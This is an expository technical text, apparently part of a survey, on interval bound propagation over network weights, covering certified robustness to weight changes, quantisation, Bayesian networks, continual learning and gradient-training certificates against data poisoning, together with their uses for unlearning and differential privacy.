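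Consider a recurrent network with h₀ = 1 and hₜ = w · hₜ₋₁ − 1, where w is in [0, 1]. After two steps, the network computes w(w − 1) − 1, which is Kearfott's x(x − 1) shifted down by 1. IBP's interval is again four times too wide, even though the input is a single number.

Different images share the same weights too, but to bound a network's accuracy over a weight box, IBP checks each image against the worst weights for that image. Suppose the networks in one half of the box misclassify only the first of two images, and those in the other half misclassify only the second. Every network in the box classifies one of the two images correctly, but IBP's lower bound on accuracy for the pair is zero.

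### Hardware faults and quantisation

*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) computes how far the weights in a layer can move before the prediction for an unperturbed image might change. If only one layer's weights change, its inputs are fixed and its outputs are linear in the weights. Linear relaxations then bound the later layers, and a bisection search finds the largest perturbation radius at which every margin bound stays positive.

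If the weights vary in two layers, the second layer receives intervals as inputs. Weng and colleagues then use interval propagation, and their formula matches the faster rule when every weight has the same radius ε. Their published lower bound adds the term ε|B| instead of subtracting it, presumably a misprint, since adding the term would make the bound unsound.

The table shows their results for changes to a single layer of a ten-layer MNIST network. The last column comes from a fault sneaking attack, which alters weights so that the network misclassifies chosen images but still classifies most others correctly.

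| Layer changed | Certified radius | Largest weight change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

The certified radius falls by a factor of about 4,000 from layer 10 to layer 7, while the size of the attack falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. They also note that the bounds get looser as they pass through more layers, which probably explains most of the drop.

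Quantisation stores weights with only a few bits, so it rounds each one to a nearby grid value. Weng and colleagues required the rounded weights to stay within a certified radius, usually the median over 100 training images. On an eight-layer network for house numbers, this raised test accuracy by around 10 percent. The certificates don't guarantee this gain, because they cover changes to only one layer at a time and half of the images have a radius below the median.

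*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) verifies the quantised network itself, because quantisation may make a robust network lose its robustness. The quantised weights are fixed integers, so only the activations are intervals. After each affine map, the network multiplies by a scale, rounds down and clips the result to the largest number it can store. These steps never reverse the order of two numbers, so IBP can get the output bounds by applying them to both ends of an interval. For example, scaling [5, 14] by 1/4 and rounding down gives [1, 3].

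Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent. Lechner and colleagues therefore round when they compute the bounds but ignore the rounding when they compute the gradient. Their verifier runs entirely on a GPU. It is also complete, which is possible with intervals here because a box of integer inputs contains finitely many points.

### Weight boxes of known probability

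A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines *probabilistic safety* as the probability that a network with weights drawn from this distribution gives a safe output for every input in a box.

Their algorithm draws a set of weights, places a box around it, and propagates the weight box and the input box together. If all the outputs are safe, every network in the weight box is safe. With independent Gaussian weights, the probability of the box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls in its interval. The algorithm repeats this thousands of times, merges overlapping safe boxes to avoid double counting, and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on probabilistic safety.

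Large networks are difficult because the probability that all the weights fall in their intervals is the product of the individual probabilities. A Gaussian weight falls within four standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.99994. The probability that all the weights do so is 0.94 for 1,000 weights, but practically zero for a million. With a million weights, a single box would have to extend about 5.3 standard deviations either side of the mean to reach a probability of 0.9, and IBP would still have to prove every network in it safe.

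Wicker and colleagues tested a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises aircraft to climb or descend. IBP gave a lower bound of 0.9739 on the probability that "descend" remains the top advice throughout certain regions, and took 136 seconds. Linear bounds gave 0.9798 but took 723 seconds. On MNIST, for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, IBP proved a probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. The perturbation radius was only 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level.

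These probabilities are computed under a Gaussian approximation of the weight distribution, because the exact distribution is intractable. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also studies the robustness of the network's final decision, using the same interval and linear bounds.

### Keeping earlier tasks within bounds

Continual learning trains a network on a series of tasks, often without access to the earlier data. Training on a new task can ruin performance on old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The weights that still work for each old task form an irregular region. Finding where several such regions overlap is NP-hard in general, but boxes are easy to intersect one coordinate at a time.

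Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, use interval bounds over the weights in InterContiNet, which gives each task a weight box inside the previous task's box. Training first moves the centre of the box to fit the new task. It then sets the radii as large as the old box allows and shrinks them by minimising the certified loss, until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen share of the ordinary accuracy.

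On one sequence of clothing-image tasks, accuracy on the first task was 95.3 percent, and the share of that accuracy to be preserved was set at 95 percent. Accuracy on the first task's training images therefore could not fall below 0.95 · 95.3 ≈ 90.5 percent, whatever the later tasks were. The guarantee doesn't cover test images, and it doesn't hold if batch normalisation keeps updating its averages, because their future values can't be bounded.

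Preventing a network from forgetting limits how much it can learn. InterContiNet finished with an average accuracy of 40.73 percent when a single network had to learn all ten MNIST digits two at a time, without being told which pair an image came from. Ordinary sequential training reached 19.01 percent, and Learning without Forgetting, a method with no guarantees, reached 49.37 percent. Training on all the digits together reached 98.49 percent.

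InTAct, from Krukowski and colleagues, penalises drift in each classifier layer's outputs instead of propagating weight intervals. If a layer has N outputs and its penalty, with strength λ, is at most p, no output drifts by more than √(Np/λ) inside the layer's box of past activations. Outside the box, the bound grows with distance from it. On a benchmark of stylised images, 96.1 to 97.0 percent of the old tasks' activation coordinates still lay in the box after the final task. But a vector with hundreds of coordinates will usually have some outside, so the weaker bound often applies. InTAct gives no guarantee for the network as a whole.

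### Finding a region of safe updates

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues separate the search for a safe region from the training that follows. They start with trained weights and a specification, such as a minimum accuracy on the original task. They then look for a *locally invariant domain*, a connected region (here a box) around those weights in which every network meets the specification.

Once every setting of the weights in a box is known to meet the specification, any training method can propose new weights using any data. If a proposed weight lies outside its interval, moving it to the nearest endpoint keeps the network in the box. The updated network then meets the specification without another test.

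A box that contains only the original weights is valid but allows no updates, so they search for a large one. Let E(T) be the average error bound that IBP gives for a weight box T, and let δ be the largest error allowed. The search looks for a box that maximises

size(T) + λ(δ − E(T)),

where the multiplier λ rises while E(T) exceeds δ and falls while there is room to spare. Gradient steps alternate between changing the box and changing λ.

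Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. IBP then computes the certificate, which is a lower bound on the actual accuracy over the box. A poor search can therefore produce a small box or a weak certificate, but the certificate is still valid.

The largest box isn't always the most useful. Suppose a margin is 2w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 1 and both weights are 1, so the margin is 1.5. A box around these weights with radii r₁ and r₂ keeps the margin from going negative if 2r₁ + 0.5r₂ ≤ 1.5. The box with the largest area has r₁ = 0.375 and r₂ = 1.5, so the less influential weight can vary four times as far as the other. If size means the sum of the radii, the largest box has r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 3, which doesn't let w₁ vary at all.

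Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best learning on the next task appeared early in the search. They therefore save and certify several boxes during the search. In later training, they use whichever box is closest to the proposed weights or gives the lowest loss on the new data.

With several tasks, the weights must stay in the intersection of all the boxes, so the room for updates keeps shrinking. Storing some old data helps because the search can then compute a new box around the current weights. With 15,000 stored images, this method beat A-GEM, which also stores old data, when one network had to distinguish all ten MNIST digits.

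### Certificates from a finite sample

A specification about future inputs needs an allowance for sampling error. For accuracy measured on N independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of

√(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With β = 0.05, this is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 12 points for 100. Applied to the IBP bounds, a single allowance covers every network in the box.

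The examples must not have influenced the training or the choice of box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data, but their published algorithm passes the training set to the box search, so a strict certificate would need a fresh set of examples after the box is chosen.

### How much room the box leaves

An experiment with two MNIST tasks illustrates how restrictive the boxes can be. After learning the first pair of digits, a network with two small convolutional layers and one fully connected layer reached only 20 percent accuracy on the second pair when its weights had to stay in the box from the basic search.

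The search used a small sample of the second task to identify the weights that most needed to change. It then froze 82.5 percent of the weights and looked for a box within which the rest could vary. Accuracy on the second task rose to 73 percent, with a standard deviation of at least 15 points between runs. Without such a sample, freezing weights that mattered for the first task gave at most 39 percent. The box can therefore leave enough room for a useful update, but finding it may require information about the second task in advance.

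Depth restricts the box further, because a weight interval in the first layer widens the activations and every later layer can widen them again. An interval in the last layer affects only the output. The search therefore tends to give the early layers very narrow intervals, which matches the tiny certified radii that Weng and colleagues found there.

For larger models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify only a small classifier on top of a frozen network. In one test, they trained linear classifiers to detect hate speech from the outputs of commercial and open language models, then updated the classifiers on five other datasets. They obtained useful lower bounds on accuracy on the original data, sometimes with little or no loss on the new data. The guarantee covers only changes to the linear classifier, not fine-tuning of the language model.

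The search is fairly quick on small networks. Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 70 seconds for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also found InterContiNet numerically unstable and noted that the learning rates in its appendix range from 10³ to 10⁻²⁰.

They suggest that developers of medical software could use such boxes to show regulators in advance that planned updates are safe, and that a company could let customers fine-tune a model while guaranteeing that it keeps its original safety behaviour. The second use would require a specification that measures the behaviour and a way to keep the fine-tuned weights inside the box. The company can enforce that limit if it runs the fine-tuning itself, but not if customers have downloaded the weights.

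## Bounding every model that training could produce

A weight box can also describe uncertainty about the training data. Someone may have tampered with part of the data, or people may later ask a company to delete their records. Each possible version of the data leads to different final weights, and there are too many versions to train on them all. If 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images may have wrong labels, there are more than 10³¹⁹ ways to choose which 100.

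*Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT; Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) trains only once but carries a box of weights through the run. After every step, the box contains the weights that any allowed version of the data would have produced. AGT covers small changes to n examples, removal of up to n examples, and replacement of up to n examples with arbitrary new ones. It assumes that the starting weights, the order of the examples and the training settings are the same for every version.

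### One training step with intervals

An ordinary training step takes a batch of b examples and computes the gradient of the loss for each one. It then subtracts the average gradient, multiplied by a learning rate α, from the weights. AGT does the same with intervals, starting from a box of width zero at the initial weights.

For each example, IBP propagates the weight box through the network, multiplying weight intervals by activation intervals as in the previous section. This gives an interval for the output and for the slope of the loss, which for squared error is proportional to the output minus the label. AGT then works backwards, multiplying this slope interval by each layer's weight intervals. An unstable ReLU gets the slope interval [0, 1], as in ReluVal. To bound the gradient for a single weight, AGT multiplies the interval for the activation entering it by the interval for the slope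 at its output.

Next, AGT finds the highest and lowest average gradient that the allowed changes could produce. Suppose one weight's gradients on a batch of four examples are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2, which average 0.3. If one example may be missing, the average can range from 0.133 (without 0.8) to 0.467 (without −0.2).

If an arbitrary example may replace one of the four, the new example's gradient could have any size, so training must clip every gradient entry, including those from the original data, to a range [−κ, κ]. With κ = 1, replacing the gradient −0.2 with 1 raises the average to 0.6, and replacing 0.8 with −1 lowers it to −0.15. For small changes to existing examples, AGT calculates how much each example's gradient bound could rise and adds the n largest increases.

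The new weight interval is

new lower end = old lower end − α · highest average gradient,
new upper end = old upper end − α · lowest average gradient.

With α = 0.1, a weight that started at exactly 1 now lies in [0.953, 0.987] if an example may be missing and in [0.94, 1.015] if one may have been replaced. From the next step on, the gradients are intervals too, because they are computed from interval weights.

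This box is sound but larger than necessary. AGT picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, while a real attacker must choose the same n examples for all weights. It also allows n changes in every batch, because all n might fall in the same one, even though a certificate for the whole dataset covers only n changes in total.

### Poisoning, unlearning and privacy

If IBP proves after training that every model in the weight box assigns a test input the same class, no allowed change to the training data alters the prediction. Certified accuracy here is the share of test inputs for which this holds and the prediction is correct.

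In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to damage the model. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy of any model the attack could produce. Some attackers plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when an input contains a certain trigger. IBP covers small triggers by propagating a box around each test input together with the weight box.

For unlearning, the box contains every model that training could produce after the removal of up to n examples. If a prediction is the same throughout this box, retraining without the deleted data would not change it. A company could therefore keep its model online through n deletion requests, as long as it only returns predictions certified in this way. SISA, a standard unlearning method, instead trains separate models on parts of the data and retrains the affected one after each request. AGT leaves traces of the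 deleted data in the weights, so it doesn't meet the usual definitions of unlearning, which require a model identical or statistically close to a retrained one.

Differential privacy limits what outputs can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Here ε is a privacy budget, not a perturbation radius. Adding noise to a model's predictions can achieve this privacy. For two classes labelled 0 and 1, one person's data can change a prediction by at most 1, so the usual method adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε.

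Many predictions would stay the same even if several people's data changed, so they should need less noise to protect privacy. But if the amount of noise depends too closely on the data, it could reveal information about them. *Smooth sensitivity*, introduced by Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith in 2007, avoids this by reducing the noise gradually as predictions become more stable. If AGT shows that no replacement of n examples changes a prediction, the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βn). Adding Cauchy noise of scale 6e^(−βn)/ε then gives ε-differential privacy for any β up to ε/6.

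With ε = 2 and β = 1/3, a prediction that withstands 15 replacements needs noise of scale 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the usual method. The scale is smaller than the usual method's only if the prediction withstands at least six replacements, and Cauchy noise produces extreme values more often than the usual noise. Sosnin and colleagues tested the approach on synthetic clusters, retinal scans and film reviews. Accuracy stayed close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the usual method needed.

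*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, also considers predictions that need no noise. If one person's data cannot change a prediction, that prediction has a local certificate of privacy with ε = 0. The paper reports such certificates for a significant proportion of users in financial, medical and language applications.

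### Why the weight box keeps growing

Training often makes different models more alike, but AGT's intervals can only get wider. Consider a model with one weight w and an input that is always 1, so that it predicts w. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is w − y. With a step of 0.1, training replaces w by

w − 0.1(w − y) = 0.9w + 0.1y.

Suppose an altered example early in training could have left a weight at either of two values, and all later examples are clean. Each later step multiplies the difference between the two values by 0.9, because both models learn from the same data.

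The weight w appears twice in the update, once as the old weight and once in the gradient, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. If w lies in [l, u], the new endpoints are l − 0.1(u − y) and u − 0.1(l − y), so the new width is 1.1(u − l). After 50 steps, the true difference has shrunk to 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of its original size, but the interval is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as wide as it was at the start, so it overestimates the difference by a factor of about 23,000.

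In every network, the new width is the old width plus α times the width of the gradient interval, so no step can narrow the box.

Writing the update as 0.9w + 0.1y fixes the example with one weight, but with several weights the wrapping effect remains. Suppose a model predicts w₁ + w₂ + w₃. One step replaces w₁ by

0.9w₁ − 0.1w₂ − 0.1w₃ + 0.1y,

and the other two weights change in the same way. Each weight now appears only once, but the coefficients' absolute values add up to 1.1. Putting a new box around the weights after each step therefore makes it 117 times as wide after 50 steps. The optimal box for all 50 steps together is only about 1.33 times as wide as the first one.

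Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 points in the plane for 14 steps, and allowed one wrong label. They bounded the weights using intervals and also using a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which can describe the training exactly. The table gives the total width of the ten weight intervals.

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
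| Exact program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Linear relaxation, all 14 steps together | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Exact program, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

They also trained the model with each of the 128 possible label flips. At least one flip reached each endpoint of every interval from the last method, so that method's box is the tightest possible. The interval box was 22 times as wide as that. Solving each step exactly and then putting a box around the weights still gave a box 13 times as wide, so most of the excess came from losing the dependencies between weights from one step to the next.

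According to Sosnin and colleagues, an earlier mixed-integer method called BiCert also solves only one training step at a time. Their own exact program covers the whole training run but needs a copy of all the weights for every step, and they tried it only on this small problem.

### Keeping the growth in check

The simplest remedy is to train for very few steps. The published settings for an MNIST classifier put all 60,000 images in one batch and make three passes over them, so training takes three steps. A film review classifier also trained for three steps. Reducing the learning rate during training also helps, because later steps widen the intervals less.

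Large batches dilute the altered examples, because n of them contribute only a share n/b of the average over a batch of b examples. In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) measured this on a small network that predicts Californian house prices, using 330 training steps for every batch size. The bound on the smooth sensitivity peaked near 6 with 250 examples per batch and near 0.4 with 4,000. With all 16,512 examples in every batch, it was close to zero.

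Clipping makes interval widths grow linearly instead of exponentially. Each average gradient lies in [−κ, κ], so a step can add at most 2ακ to an interval's width. With α = 0.1 and κ = 1, an interval that starts at width zero is at most 10 wide after 50 steps. This limit holds even if all the training data changes, so a box that reaches it gives no information about the effect of altering only n examples.

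Fine-tuning only the last layers keeps all earlier weights fixed, so the activations entering the trained layers are exact unless the attacker can also change the inputs.

Tighter bounds on each forward pass can also help. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, extended CROWN to weight intervals. This extension gave narrower weight boxes than IBP for deeper networks, but IBP sometimes did better for shallow, wide ones. One reason is that the order of multiplication affects the width of a product of several interval matrices, and CROWN multiplies from the output backwards. They compute both bounds and keep the tighter one for each number. They found that IBP worked best for the backward pass.

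A mixed-integer program can replace IBP for several training steps at a time. In a linear regression with 16 steps, Ghitu and Wicker lowered the smooth sensitivity bound from about 0.25 to 0.015 by solving all 16 together. The tighter bound made the private predictions four to six times more accurate.

### How many altered examples the certificates withstand

The 2024 paper tested AGT on four poisoning problems. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons trained for a single pass on the largest dataset, which had about two million records of household electricity use. With batches of 10,000, the bounds on the network's squared error stayed informative even when every record could change by a limited amount. The bounds became looser with wider or deeper networks, smaller batches and higher learning rates.

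For retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network to tell normal from abnormal eyes, leaving out drusen, the rarest of three abnormalities. They then fine-tuned its dense layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of them showing drusen. The certificate shows that the new data helped only if the certified accuracy stays above the accuracy before fine-tuning. With wrong labels alone, it stayed above until about 600 drusen images per batch (20 percent) could be mislabelled. With pixel changes alone, it fell below at ε = 0.02 and about 500 images.

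Backdoor certificates were much weaker. Even with clean training data, a trigger that could change each pixel by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50 percent. A tighter verifier could improve this result without retraining.

The MNIST test compared AGT with two existing defences against wrong labels. The classifier was linear and used 32 features computed from each image. *Deep partition aggregation* splits the training data into thousands of parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote, so a wrong label can affect only one vote. This method certified more images than AGT for every number of wrong labels, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training, while AGT took a few seconds. *Randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to the labels, also did better than AGT unless very few labels could be wrong. AGT does particularly badly on problems with many classes because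 its interval bounds on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss are loose.

The fourth problem used PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. Its convolutional layers stayed fixed while its dense layers learned from a video with difficult lighting. Fine-tuning improved the predictions. However, the certified error rose with the number of steering angles that could be wrong, and how fast it rose depended strongly on how wrong each angle could be.

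With interval arithmetic, AGT should take about four times as long as ordinary training, though Sosnin and colleagues typically measured less than twice as long. The main obstacle to larger models is that the box gets looser with every layer and every training step. The team's film review classifier has about 77,000 trained weights on top of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose own weights stayed fixed.

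Ghitu and Wicker reset the box during training by adding noise to the weights in proportion to the size of the box, which makes the weights differentially private. These weights can be made public, so training can continue from them with a box of width zero. Each reset uses part of the privacy budget, but the private weights can then be used to answer any number of queries without using more. Noisy predictions use more of the budget with every query.

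The noise grows with the number of weights, so the main tests used very small models. One had 45 weights and classified five MNIST digits, and another had nine weights and classified film reviews from the output of a fixed text encoder. Without the small failure probability that some definitions of privacy allow, these models needed ε = 15 and ε = 5, respectively, to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

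The standard method, DP-SGD, adds noise at every training step. It reached that accuracy at ε = 1 when Ghitu and Wicker tuned it fully. It did worse than their method only in some comparisons where both used the same training settings. Their method also takes about ten times as much computation as AGT with a single n, because it needs a separate box for each of several values of n.
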